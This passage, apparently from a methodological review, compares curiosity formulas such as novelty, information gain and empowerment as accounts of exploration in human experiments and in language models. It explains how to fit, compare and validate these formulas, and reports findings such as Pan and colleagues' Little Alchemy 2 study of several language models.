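The 57 people in Modirshanechi and colleagues' analysis also kept visiting the random region. Those who had found 2 francs searched for about as long in the fifth episode as in the second, and some who had found 4 francs kept exploring although there was nothing better to find. When the researchers later asked participants to draw the connections between the pictures, 30 of them correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, so being lost doesn't fully explain the exploration.

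The researchers compared four formulas. Three were for novelty, information gain and surprise, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial estimates of payment were optimistic. They fitted each formula to two-thirds of the participants and scored it on the rest. Novelty was the most probable formula for most participants, and information gain came second. Novelty also came first in each of the three payment groups. It predicted over 40% of individual clicks in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

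Of the three experiments, this one best compares the curiosity formulas, because the competing models shared the same architecture and differed only in the intrinsic reward. But each model had 27 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the models as tools for summarizing data more than as theories of the mind. Many participants also had a reason to search the 50 random pictures because they hoped to find more money. Participants who had already found 4 francs provide better evidence of a taste for novelty itself, and they explored less.

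### Why the winners differ

The three experiments seem to disagree about what people seek, but they hardly tested the same formulas.

| Formula | Ten and colleagues | Poli and colleagues | Modirshanechi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Best, combined with competence | Predicted leaving and the next choice | Not tested |
| Novelty | Only as an additional check | Predicted the next choice | Best |
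| Information gain | Not tested | Not tested | Second |
| Surprise | Not tested | Not tested | Behind novelty |
| Empowerment | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

These studies did not compare learning progress with novelty in the large environment, or test information gain in the games with a few activities. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusion to cover measures of progress, because these also fade as experience accumulates. If they are right, learning progress would explain exploration less well than novelty in their environment, even though it did well with the monsters and the hedge.

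Even within one dataset, which formula fits best depends on which formulas are compared. In *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021) reanalyzed the choices of 159 people from the monster task with 16 formulas built from competence, uncertainty (how variable the feedback had been) and the recent change in each. They also estimated how many past guesses each person's calculation covered, which the earlier study had fixed at 15. The formula that most often fitted best combined competence with the recent changes in competence and uncertainty. For 92% of participants, at least one of the new formulas fitted better than the original two-part formula. Some of that advantage may come from trying 16 formulas, but "learning progress" evidently meant something slightly different in the two analyses.

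The tasks also offer different things to be curious about. After 15 compulsory guesses per family, none of the monster families is new, but a participant can still get better at predicting them. The 50 random pictures offer plenty of novelty but very little to get better at. A person who enjoys both novelty and progress could therefore look like a progress seeker in the monster task and a novelty seeker in the picture task.

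People may also adopt whichever strategy works in their current environment. In a 2021 experiment by Xu and colleagues, novelty best explained how people explored, but the environment closely resembled the straight line on which novelty-seeking agents excelled in the simulations. Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment in a tree-shaped environment, where a novelty seeker does badly. If people changed strategy there, the original result would be evidence of how people explore line-like environments more than of what they value.

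A finding that a language model "seeks novelty" on one task would have the same weakness. It would mean only that novelty predicted the model's choices better than the other candidates the researcher tested, in an environment with one particular structure. The finding would be more convincing if the same formula also predicted choices best in a second environment that favors a different strategy.

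### Rebuilding the tasks in text

For a language model, the researcher has to replace the pictures with descriptions and the disks with named actions. Meaningless names such as "room K7" avoid the associations of words like "library" or "storeroom". The environment should also be new, because Modirshanechi and colleagues published their participants' choices online, where later training data may include them. A generator like that of Gruaz and colleagues can supply a new maze for each run. The researcher can use a task rebuilt this way to rank the curiosity formulas, but needs further contrasts to distinguish a drive from imitation.

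The instructions should not include a request to explore or learn. Ten and colleagues asked about half of their participants to maximize their learning about all four families and told them there would be a test. These participants spent 37% of their free choices on the unlearnable family, compared with 23% for those with neutral instructions. The average weight on competence also changed sign, from a preference for easier families to a preference for harder ones. Neutral instructions for a language model would list only the available actions and the number of moves.

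Feedback can act as an unstated instruction to score well. Even the neutral version of the monster task told people whether each guess was correct, and a model trained on problems with right answers may treat "correct" as a score. The text could instead report what the monster ate. Poli and colleagues' game works this way, since the player just sees where the character reappears. In the large environment, the researcher could remove the money and make the goal a door that leads back to the start, much as in the simulations without payment.

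The model also needs a usable record of past trials, and the way the transcript presents them can favor one formula. A table showing how often the model has visited each room would supply the count that the novelty formula uses. With a plain chronological log, the model has to do its own counting and may overlook some results. The researcher can check for this by asking the model to describe the connections between rooms, as Modirshanechi and colleagues did with people, in a copy of the transcript that is then discarded.

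Labels and the order of options need shuffling in every run, as with the colored buttons. Poli and colleagues varied which character had which hiding pattern across participants. In the experiment with 50 random pictures, everyone had the same pictures in the same positions, so one unusually attractive picture could have drawn many people to the same place.

All runs of one language model use the same weights, so 57 runs are not equivalent to 57 people, and repeating the same prompt may produce nearly the same session each time. Drawing a new maze for each run gives the model different choices. Gruaz and colleagues typically used 50 environments for each combination of settings. Every run should start with an empty context so that nothing carries over from the previous maze. Within a run, the model should go through the same maze several times, because novelty and information gain took several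 episodes to become distinguishable.

The whole session must fit in the model's context window. If each move takes 40 tokens, the 10,000 steps that Gruaz and colleagues simulated would take 400,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning the model writes. A session as long as the monster task, with 60 compulsory and 250 free choices, would take 12,400 tokens. Before running the language model, the researcher can simulate each formula for the planned number of moves. If the simulated agents still behave alike at the end, the session is too short or the maze is the wrong shape.

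A prepared log can save moves by opening the transcript with, for example, 40 presses of button E and four of button F, so that the formulas already disagree on the first free choice. Compulsory trials serve a similar purpose in experiments with people. But the log records choices that the model didn't make, and the model may continue any pattern in them. If the log ends with many presses of E in a row, another press of E could reflect either surprise seeking or repetition. The researcher can reduce this ambiguity by varying the order of the prepared presses between runs while keeping the totals the same.

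## Fitting, comparing and checking the predictors

After a language model has played the tasks, a researcher can score every curiosity formula and every imitation predictor on the same choices. The scores are easy to misread, so much of the work is checking before and after the fit. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, recommend simulating the candidates before the experiment, looking for the expected effect in the raw data, fitting and comparing the candidates, and then simulating them again with the fitted values. Checking the raw data first can make the later steps unnecessary. In Wilson and Collins's experience, a fitted model is unlikely to reveal an effect that doesn't appear in simpler analyses. If a language model presses untouched buttons no more often than familiar ones, there is little point in fitting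 the information-gain formula to its presses.

### Fixing the candidates and the nuisance terms

The researcher should write down every candidate before collecting the main data. Each curiosity formula needs a stated reward, observer, prior and choice rule. Each imitation predictor needs a stated base model, header and any correction for label length. Lee and colleagues (2019) count selective treatment of hypotheses among questionable research practices. They note that more than 100 psychology journals have adopted registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the results exist.

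Prompts usually need some trial and error, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering in stages. Researchers first register how they will develop and validate the prompts, and add the final protocol once the prompts work. The plan should also state which comparisons to group when controlling the error rate, because each prompt variant and way of reading the answers adds a comparison.

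Each candidate also needs nuisance terms, which capture influences on the choices that the researcher is not studying:

P(k) ∝ exp(β·V(k) + w·ln h(k) + position(k) + label(k) + c·recent(k))

V(k) is the intrinsic value of option k, h(k) is its probability under the imitation predictor, and β, w and c are fitted weights. ∝ means that the researcher divides each result by the total for all options. Setting w to 0 gives a purely drive-based candidate, setting β to 0 gives a purely imitative one, and fitting both gives a combined one. When β is 0, w acts as the imitation predictor's inverse temperature.

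The position and label terms absorb steady preferences, such as a liking for the first option in the list. Only the differences between positions matter, so one position serves as the zero point, as the left-hand disk did in Modirshanechi and colleagues' picture task. Leaving out such a term distorts the estimates of the others. When Wilson and Collins simulated players who favored one side and fitted them without a side term, the estimates of the inverse temperature became much less accurate, because the fit treated the steady preference as noise.

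The term recent(k) measures how often the player has chosen option k lately. It moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each choice of that option and towards 0 after each choice of another. With a fraction of 0.3, two presses of a button raise its value from 0 to 0.51, and a press of another button then lowers it to 0.36. A fit can wrongly attribute the effects of curiosity to this term, because a player who seeks information may also stay with one button until there is nothing left to learn from it. Every candidate should therefore have the same repetition term, and the researcher should report the fits with and without it.

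A language model may also name a button that doesn't exist or decline to choose. Deleting these answers is safe only if they are unrelated to the values of the options, and a model might well stop choosing once it has learned everything. If the prompt allows the model to stop, stopping should count as a fifth option. All candidates can share one fitted rate for the other invalid answers.

The fit also needs to allow for valid but inexplicable choices. Mixing 2% uniform guessing into each formula keeps the probability of each of four options at 0.005 or more, so one strange press lowers the log-likelihood by at most 5.3 points. Without this allowance, a press that a formula gave a probability of 0.00001 would lower its log-likelihood by 11.5 points, and the formula could lose the whole comparison because of that one press.

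### Testing the procedure on simulated players

Before fitting a formula to real choices, the researcher should test the fitting procedure with parameter recovery. A program generates choices from the formula with known settings, and the researcher fits the formula to those choices and compares the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times with a reward-learning formula, simulating 1,000 choices between two slot machines each time. Estimates of the inverse temperature were good for values between about 1 and 10, and worse outside that range.

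High inverse temperatures are hard to recover because they all produce nearly the same behavior. Suppose one of four buttons always offers 0.22 bits more information gain than the rest. The formula gives that button a 96% probability of being chosen at an inverse temperature of 20 and 99.95% at 40. A player with the lower value would choose it every time in almost half of all 20-choice sessions, and the choices in those sessions would not distinguish the two values.

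Model recovery applies the same idea to the comparison. The researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to each dataset, and records how often the model that generated the data scores best in a table called a confusion matrix. Wilson and Collins tested five models, including one that responded at random and one that combined reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices. When the simulated choices were noisy, the combined model scored best on only 30% of the datasets it had generated, and a simpler model scored best on the rest.

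How often a model wins on its own data is different from how likely a winning model is to have generated the data. If all five models were equally likely beforehand, a win for the combined model meant a 97% chance that it had generated the data. A win for the random model meant only a 54% chance, even though that model always won on its own data. A combination of information gain and imitation may behave like the combined model. If so, a loss would be only weak evidence that information gain plays no part, while a win would be stronger evidence that it does.

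Modirshanechi and colleagues ran this check on their four formulas. For each formula, they repeated the whole comparison on five groups of 60 simulated players, each group about the size of their sample of 57 participants, and identified the right formula every time. To save time, they started each search from the values fitted to the real participants. This made the test a little easier, because those values were close to the ones that had generated the simulated data.

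### Finding the best values

In maximum-likelihood fitting, a program searches for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The search can stop at a local peak, where every small change makes the fit worse even though better values exist elsewhere. Researchers usually guard against this by restarting the search from many random points. In the monster task, Ten and colleagues restarted the search for each participant until it had matched its best result 50 times.

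A formula can also contain more parameters than any data could determine. In Ten and colleagues' formula, the softmax temperature multiplied the weights on both competence and learning progress, so doubling it and halving the weights would leave every prediction unchanged. They therefore rescaled each participant's pair of weights to a standard length before interpreting them. A researcher who compared the raw weights of two language models might find a meaningless difference.

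Short sessions can also produce extreme parameter estimates. If a language model takes the highest-valued option on all 20 choices, the best-fitting inverse temperature is infinite, and in at least one published fit to language models the estimate reached its upper limit. Hierarchical Bayesian fitting reduces this problem by estimating all the sessions together. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* assumes that each player's parameters come from a normal distribution for that player's group, which pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the group's average. Language model sessions could be grouped by prompt or maze.

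Bayesian fitting requires a prior for each parameter, and *Comment on Modelling in Cognitive Science* warns that supposedly uninformative priors can be very informative. For example, suppose a researcher uses a uniform prior on inverse temperature from 0 to 100, and one option is worth 0.5 more than each of its three rivals. About 92% of the prior then falls on values that give the best option a choice probability above 95%, so the researcher is assuming almost perfectly consistent choices before seeing any. Simulating choices from the prior alone reveals this assumption.

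### Sampling temperature and option probabilities

When a language model answers with a single token and no reasoning beforehand, the fitted inverse temperature is divided by the sampling temperature. Suppose that at a sampling temperature of 1, the model gives one button a probability of 0.79 and three others 0.07 each, and the fitted inverse temperature is 5. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it would choose the first button 98% of the time and the fitted value would be 10. At a sampling temperature of 2, the figures would be 53% and 2.5. At 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it would appear completely certain even if that answer had a probability of 0.26 and the other three were each just under 0.25.

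The same model reading the same transcript can therefore appear strongly or weakly driven, depending on the sampling temperature the experimenter chose. If the model reasons before answering, the temperature also changes the reasoning, and the simple division no longer holds. Researchers should keep the temperature fixed, report it, and avoid treating a higher fitted value as a stronger drive.

If the interface reveals the probability of each option, the researcher can fit those probabilities and skip the sampled choices. The score for one choice is then:

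score = Σ q(k) · ln p(k)

Here q(k) is the language model's probability for option k, p(k) is the predictor's, and the sum runs over the options. This is the predictor's average log-likelihood over infinitely many samples of the language model's choice.

Reading a language model's probabilities directly can give a much more precise comparison than sampling its choices. Suppose the model gives four buttons probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. One predictor gives them 0.35, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, and a second gives them 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. The first predictor is slightly better, with a score of −1.287 against −1.290. This difference can be calculated directly from the model's four probabilities, but with sampled choices alone it would take about 24,000 draws to reach two standard errors.

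One reading of the model's choice probabilities describes only one transcript, so the researcher still needs many different histories. For a model that reasons first, the probabilities after the reasoning are of little use, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer. The researcher can instead run the model many times from the same transcript and use the share of runs that end in each choice.

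### A comparison on 200 choices

Suppose a language model plays ten sessions of 20 choices each, with a new panel of four buttons in each session. The researcher has only the sampled choices and compares three candidates: information gain, an imitation predictor built from a base model, and a combination of the two. To keep the example small, the candidates have no nuisance terms, so each predictor adds one fitted weight.

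A candidate with more parameters can always fit the same data at least as well, so the raw log-likelihoods favor the combination. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = k · ln T − 2 · LL

LL is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting values, k is the number of fitted parameters, and T is the number of choices. The preferred predictor is the one with the lowest BIC. With 200 choices, the penalty is 5.3 points per parameter.

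| Predictor | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | −277.3 | 554.5 | 0.25 |
| Information gain | 1 | −230 | 465.3 | 0.32 |
| Imitation | 1 | −210 | 425.3 | 0.35 |
| Both | 2 | −205 | 420.6 | 0.36 |

Imitation beats information gain by 40 points. The combination beats imitation by 4.7 points, which corresponds to odds of roughly 10 to 1 in its favor if the two were equally likely beforehand. Adding the same three nuisance terms to every candidate would increase each one's penalty by 15.9 points.

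If the fitted β is positive, the narrow win shows that information gain predicts something in these choices that this imitation predictor does not. A negative β could improve the fit just as much, but it would mean that, controlling for imitation, the language model avoided informative buttons.

Information gain adds little to the imitation predictor. On its own, it improves log-likelihood by 47.3 points over chance, but adding it to imitation improves log-likelihood by only 5 points. Imitation therefore already accounts for 89% of that 47.3-point improvement.

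The remaining 5 points don't show that information gain is the quantity that matters. Novelty, computed from a count of past presses, might add as much. The researcher can check by fitting novelty together with imitation, and then all three predictors together. If both pairs score −205 and the trio scores −204.8, the researcher cannot tell the two rewards apart from these choices. A better imitation predictor might also account for the 5 points. If the same base model with a different header scored −203 alone, its BIC would be 411.3, well below that of the present combination. The table gives no evidence about whether the language model computes information gain or acts because of it.

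### How many observations there are

The BIC calculation treats 200 choices as 200 separate pieces of evidence. Choices within a session depend on each other, but this isn't a problem by itself, because each prediction already accounts for the earlier presses. Repeating the same session is a more serious problem.

If all ten sessions had used the same panel and prompt, and the language model had made the same 20 choices each time, the log-likelihoods in the table would be unchanged, but the data would contain only 20 different choices. For those 20, imitation has a log-likelihood of −21 and a BIC of 45.0, while the combination has a log-likelihood of −20.5 and a BIC of 47.0, so imitation now has the better BIC.

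Copying choices also makes false positives more likely. If information gain were irrelevant, the combination would still have the better BIC in about 2% of experiments with 200 independent choices, and in about 47% of experiments with 20 choices copied ten times.

Repeated runs of one prompt are rarely identical. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that they may be independent draws from the language model's output, but not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Treating the runs as participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't solve this because the draws still come from one distribution, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out. A thousand runs of one prompt can measure the language model's behavior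 on that prompt very precisely without showing how it behaves on other prompts.

The sample size should therefore be the number of mazes, panels or prompt wordings, with the runs grouped within them. For m runs per maze and a correlation ρ between runs in the same maze, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten runs in each of ten mazes, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 18 independent runs. *A validity-guided workflow* similarly recommends basing sample sizes on independent units and estimating their variability from pilot runs of the language model instead of from human data.

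Adding more language models helps less than it may seem. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework* notes that models are not independent, since developers train newer ones partly on text that older ones produced. If five assistants all press the unpredictable button, they may have learned to do so from the same source.

### Held-out sessions and flexible formulas

Cross-validation tests a predictor on data not used to fit it. For the ten panels, the researcher can fit the weights on nine, score the predictor on the tenth, and repeat until each panel has been held out once. The researcher has to hold out whole panels, because holding out randomly selected choices would leave other parts of the same sessions in the fitting data. Modirshanechi and colleagues also held out whole participants, so they could compare 27-parameter formulas with a 19-parameter one without adding a penalty for the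 extra parameters.

Held-out scores are usually a little worse than fitted ones. In the example, imitation might drop from −210 to −211 and the combination from −205 to −207, leaving the combination ahead by an average of 0.4 per panel. If this advantage has a standard deviation of 1 across panels, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1. Ten panels would then be too few to establish that information gain adds anything, despite the 10-to-1 odds from BIC.

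Held-out panels come from the same task as the panels used for fitting. A harder test is to apply the fitted weights to a new task, such as choosing which monster family to guess about. A formula that fit some quirk of the panels should lose its advantage there. The inverse temperature may need refitting on a few sessions of the new task, because the rewards can have a different scale.

Flexibility is hard to measure by counting parameters, and Palminteri and colleagues list how else to assess a model's complexity as an open question. A formula may have only one fitted weight, but researchers may also have adjusted its prior, time window and type of observer by hand until the fit looked good. BIC does not penalize these adjustments. With 200 independent choices and ten useless, unrelated versions of a curiosity term, the chance that at least one would beat imitation alone is about 19%. Researchers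 have the same freedom when they choose headers and base models for imitation. Choosing the versions on some panels and scoring them on others removes the advantage for both curiosity and imitation.

A base model's billions of weights don't count as parameters here, because its developers fixed them before the language model made these choices. They would count if the researcher trained the base model further on the language model's own presses. The base model would then probably predict the presses very well whatever had produced them, and it would no longer be an imitation predictor.

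### Simulating from the winner

The best predictor of the next choice may be unable to generate the behavior itself. Palminteri and colleagues compare such a predictor to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is often right but explains nothing about weather. They simulated a learner choosing between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and swapped these rates after 15 trials. They then fitted two simple rules to the learner's choices, one that repeated the previous choice with a fixed probability and one that tended to stay after a reward and switch after a failure.

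The repetition rule predicted the learner's choices better, although it did not use rewards. When the researchers had each rule generate its own choices with its fitted values, the repetition rule could not adjust to the swap at all. It had predicted well only because it received the learner's real choices after every trial. In their sample of about 300 studies, up to 82% of those that used computational models included no simulations and so could not have caught this failure.

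For the panel, suppose the language model presses a random button about eight times in each session and then never again. The researcher simulates many new sessions with the combined predictor, adding the predictor's own presses and their results to the transcript. If the simulated presses of the random button also stop after about eight, the predictor has passed a test that its log-likelihood could not provide. If they continue, it has failed to explain the most interesting part of the language model's behavior, even if it has the lowest BIC. The researcher should also simulate sessions with the rival predictors, because an effect that every predictor reproduces doesn't favor any of them.

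Checking only a single effect can also mislead. In a second example from Palminteri and colleagues, a reward-learning formula reproduced the swap but not how strongly successive choices depended on each other. A formula based only on past choices predicted the data better but did not reproduce the swap. The researchers could see that both formulas were incomplete only by checking two effects.

Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 1,500 players per formula and compared them with people on 43 statistics, such as the number of clicks in each episode and the share of time in the random region. Novelty seekers reproduced most of the statistics best, though the researchers call the match far from perfect. The researchers excluded simulated players that got stuck or took far longer than the rest: 13% of the novelty seekers, 18% of the information-gain seekers, 35% of the surprise seekers and 42%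 of the players without an intrinsic reward. They had excluded only about 10% of people on similar grounds, so the high rates for surprise seekers and players without an intrinsic reward are evidence against those two formulas.

Ten and colleagues also simulated their winning formula, and it reproduced how participants divided their time between the monster families. But the simulation used the real participants' success rates, so it tested the choices between activities that the formula produces, but not whether the formula would still work for a player whose learning depended on its own choices.

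### How much is left to predict

Even after these checks, the winning formula may explain only part of what is predictable in the choices. The log-likelihood alone doesn't show how much it misses, because even a perfect predictor would score below zero on a player who sometimes chooses at random. Wilson and Collins therefore place little weight on the average likelihood per choice as an absolute measure. In one of their simulations, a formula predicted a different kind of player better than the kind it describes, only because the other player's choices were less noisy. Any formula may seem to fit a language model better at a low sampling temperature for the same reason.

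When a language model reveals its option probabilities, the researcher can calculate the best possible score, which is unknown for people. No predictor can be expected to do better than the probabilities from which the choices came. Suppose these probabilities score −180 on the 200 choices, so that the predictable part is the 97.3 points between chance and −180. The combination's held-out score of −207 accounts for 72% of it, and imitation alone accounts for 68%. The combination leaves 27 points unexplained, far more than the 4 that information gain adds.

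When the probabilities are hidden, a small recurrent network can estimate how much of the behavior is predictable. The network reads the presses and results in order, keeps a running summary of them, and predicts the next press without any theory of curiosity or imitation. It needs far more than 200 choices for training, but a language model can supply thousands from new panels. If the network scores −190 on the held-out choices, at least 87.3 points are predictable. The combination appears to cover 81% of them, but that figure is too high because the network has not learned every predictable pattern, and a poorly trained network can make any formula look nearly complete.

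The researcher can examine the choices on which the network most outperforms the combination to find what the combination misses. These choices may follow a change in a button's behavior, or they may all involve the last button in the list, which would suggest a missing nuisance term. The researcher needs to test any new formula based on these choices on fresh panels, because it was written to fit the old ones.

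## What fits to language models have found

In Little Alchemy 2, the game that Pan and colleagues used to study uncertainty and empowerment, a player starts with four of the 720 elements: water, fire, earth and air. Every pair of starting elements produces something, but only about 1.3% of all possible combinations do (3,452 of 259,560), so random guessing becomes less useful as the player's collection grows.

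### People in Little Alchemy 2

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analyzed the games of 29,493 anonymous online players. Nobody paid the players, who made an average of 158 attempts and ended with an average of 51 elements. The researchers compared two accounts of how players chose what to combine. In the first, players favor elements they have rarely used, according to this bonus:

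U(e) = √(log T / (t(e) + 1))

T is the number of trials so far, and t(e) is the number of times the player has used element e. After 100 trials, the bonus is 2.15 for an unused element, 1.07 for one used three times, and 0.43 for one used 24 times.

In the second account, players seek empowerment, measured here by counting the different elements that a new element can lead to rather than by the general formula given earlier. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" leads to one, so combining life with clay, which makes a human, is more empowering than combining life with space, which makes an alien.

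Players can't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers had to approximate what a player might guess. They trained two neural networks on parts of the game's recipe list, using numerical representations of words learned from Wikipedia articles. One network predicted whether a combination would work, and the other predicted what it would produce. The estimated empowerment of combining A and B is then:

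Emp(A + B) = P(works) · Σ P(result is i) · Emp(i)

For each choice, Brändle and colleagues compared the combination the player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment and a bonus for rarely used elements both helped predict which was the real choice, with weights of 0.38 and 0.22. People were also more likely to keep playing after they had made empowering elements. This suggests that players value empowerment, although a player who only wanted to make many discoveries would also expect more of them after making an empowering element such as a human.

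A combination must work to lead to new elements, so a preference for likely successes can look like a preference for empowerment. Suppose one combination has an 80% chance of working and leads to ten further elements, while another has a 10% chance and leads to 50. Their empowerment values are 8 and 5, so a player who cares about empowerment would choose the first, but so would a player who cares only about success. To separate the two preferences, the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but its weight was only 0.08. This weight is not strictly comparable with the original one because the analysis used the game's true recipes instead of the networks' guesses. Still, much of the original effect may have been a preference for combinations that work.

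The researchers also built two smaller versions of the game with the same recipes. One kept the normal names and pictures, while the other had scrambled pictures and invented names such as "vode" and "phrime". The weight on empowerment was 0.30 for the 97 people who played the normal version and −0.05 for the 98 who played the scrambled one. People who couldn't recognize the elements didn't favor the empowering ones, so the original players must have relied on what they knew about the world. A drive for empowerment would also need such knowledge, because players have to estimate how empowering an element is before they can seek it out.

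### Five language models in the same game

Pan and colleagues gave the game to GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. On every trial, the prompt contained the rules, the current collection of elements and the history of attempts. Each run lasted 500 trials. The team ran each model five times at each of four sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, except for o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1.

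| Player | Average number of elements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The table's comparison of people with language models is unfair to people. Their figure counts discoveries in the first 500 trials, but 90% of them stopped sooner, while every model used its full allowance. The large gap between o1 and the other models is easier to interpret. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, and both discovered far more than the models that don't.

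In the regression of choices on uncertainty and empowerment, most models had an empowerment weight close to zero and well below the human weight. Both weights were higher for o1 than for people. Pan and colleagues conclude that the ordinary models explored mainly by seeking uncertainty, whereas o1 balanced uncertainty with empowerment.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, check its past attempts and consider which elements open up more possibilities, its average rose from 35 elements to 43, but the difference was not statistically significant.

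### What the two weights measure

"Uncertainty" in this regression is only a count of past use, so it is closer to novelty than to surprise or information gain. An element that gave a completely surprising result in each of ten combinations has the same uncertainty as one that failed predictably ten times.

A player can also score highly on this measure just by avoiding repetition. Suppose a player has ten elements, has tried water in eight of its ten possible pairings (counting water with itself), and has not yet used steam. Steam then has ten untried pairings and water has two. If the player picks at random from the untried pairings, steam will come up five times as often as water, even though the player has no preference for neglected elements. Brändle and colleagues had a similar problem with people, because they could not fully distinguish uncertainty seeking from random choice in their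 recovery analysis.

Avoiding repetition may also explain the effect of sampling temperature. Pan and colleagues found that raising the temperature strongly increased the weight on uncertainty (an interaction of 2.91) and had no reliable effect on the weight on empowerment (0.20, p = 0.29). A higher temperature is very unlikely to strengthen a model's preference for information. At low temperatures, however, the models often repeated combinations that had already failed. A model that keeps combining water and fire, for example, is choosing two of its most heavily used elements, which lowers the weight on uncertainty. Added randomness interrupts the repetition, so the weight rises. Consistent with this explanation, the models repeated fewer failures at higher temperatures and tried more new combinations, most of which also failed.

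A term for recent use would help separate these possibilities, but the regression didn't include one. Recent use might matter a great deal, since people in Little Alchemy 2 strongly preferred elements they had just used. The original game encourages this by leaving the elements of a failed combination in the work area, but people also did it in the smaller version, which had no work area.

The weight on empowerment is also hard to interpret. The regression had no separate term for the chance of success, so a model that chose combinations only because they were likely to work could appear to seek empowerment. The researchers raised an element's empowerment score whenever it helped to make something new and lowered it slightly after a failure, so a model that kept reusing whatever had just worked would get a positive weight too.

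One of DeepSeek-R1's decisions shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. On trial 200 of one game, it reviewed its collection and its earlier failures, found that it had not yet combined city with water, and predicted that this might make a port or harbor. It had also considered combinations with "continent", which Pan and colleagues regard as more empowering, but didn't choose one. Its written reasoning was about what would probably work and relied on ordinary knowledge of where cities and harbors are.

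Ordinary text contains knowledge about which ingredients are productive, which makes it hard to claim that a model's choices reflect a drive. The networks that estimated empowerment for people started from how words are used in Wikipedia. A base model has learned from far more text, and it would probably rate "human" as a more productive ingredient than "alien" without having played the game. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) found that a language model playing this game did worse at making a specified target item when they removed the meanings of the words. When the aim was instead to find as many items as possible, even a model that could read the names did no better than random choice.

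The models may also have seen the game's recipes in training, since Little Alchemy 2 came out in 2017 and players have posted lists of combinations online. A model that remembers a recipe doesn't need curiosity to find the element. But memory can't fully explain o1's score. A player with perfect recall would make something new on every trial, while o1 did so on only about a third of them. The other models were probably trained on similar lists and still found far fewer elements, although o1's longer reasoning may have helped it recall more.

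Pan and colleagues could have built the missing imitation predictor from existing data or models. The human dataset contains 4.7 million choices, enough to estimate what people with a similar collection tend to try next. Meta has also released the base versions of both Llama models, and either could serve as a predictor. If such a predictor explained o1's choices as well as empowerment does, the high weight on empowerment would be little evidence of what o1 values.

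### What the internal evidence adds

Pan and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 70B to find out why the ordinary models ignored empowerment. The model processes text in 80 successive layers, and they trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 components for each one. The component that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2, the one that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72, and the one that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. The researchers infer that the model settles on a choice before it has computed which elements are empowering.

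The correlations reported earlier are too large to be explained by searching through so many components. With 5,000 independent observations, the best of 8,192 unrelated components would reach a correlation of only about 0.06. Observations from a single game aren't independent, because an element's count on one trial is almost the same as on the trial before, but this seems unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.73 by itself.

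The conclusion that the model thinks too fast is less secure. In layer 1, the network has barely begun to combine an element's name with the rest of the prompt. If the model often uses water, a layer 1 component that responds to the word "water" will predict its choices, even though the network hasn't computed a choice yet. Switching off the empowerment component in layer 72 still affected the model's choices in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which also suggests that the network computes them later.

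The smaller Llama model gave different results. Its best component for choices was in layer 15 of 32, between the best components for uncertainty (layer 7) and empowerment (layer 22). Switching off the empowerment component changed little, but switching off the uncertainty component reduced the weight on uncertainty and the number of elements the model found.

This is better causal evidence about uncertainty than the larger model provides, because the same intervention there left too few valid moves for a regression. But it is also consistent with a component that helps the model keep track of what it has already tried, since losing that would also lead to more repetition and fewer discoveries. The smaller model found only nine elements on average even without the intervention, so there was little exploration to explain.

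The researchers also tried strengthening the components in the larger model. If the uncertainty component drove the model to use neglected elements, strengthening it should have made the model try them more often. Instead, even small changes in either direction disrupted the game. Strengthening the empowerment component didn't increase the number of discoveries either. Interpreting these failures requires knowing how much damage comes from altering an unrelated component of similar strength.

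### Directed and random exploration in gambling tasks

Most other fits to language models come from bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring in these tasks. In directed exploration, the player gives extra value to machines they know little about. In random exploration, the player's choices are partly random, so they sometimes try a machine with a lower estimated payout.

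Early work on language models, including Binz and Schulz's tests of GPT-3, found little directed exploration. Nisioti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which only GPT-4 explored successfully, and only when the researchers gave it an external memory aid.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* fitted this formula to both people and newer models:

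P(k) ∝ exp(β · [Q(k) + φ·S(k) + ρ·same(k)])

Q(k) is the estimated average payout of machine k, and S(k) is the uncertainty of that estimate, expressed as a standard deviation. A simulated learner computes both from the payouts the player has seen. The term same(k) is 1 if the player chose machine k on the previous round and 0 otherwise. A positive φ is a bonus for uncertainty and so indicates directed exploration. A low β indicates random exploration, and ρ measures the tendency to repeat a choice.

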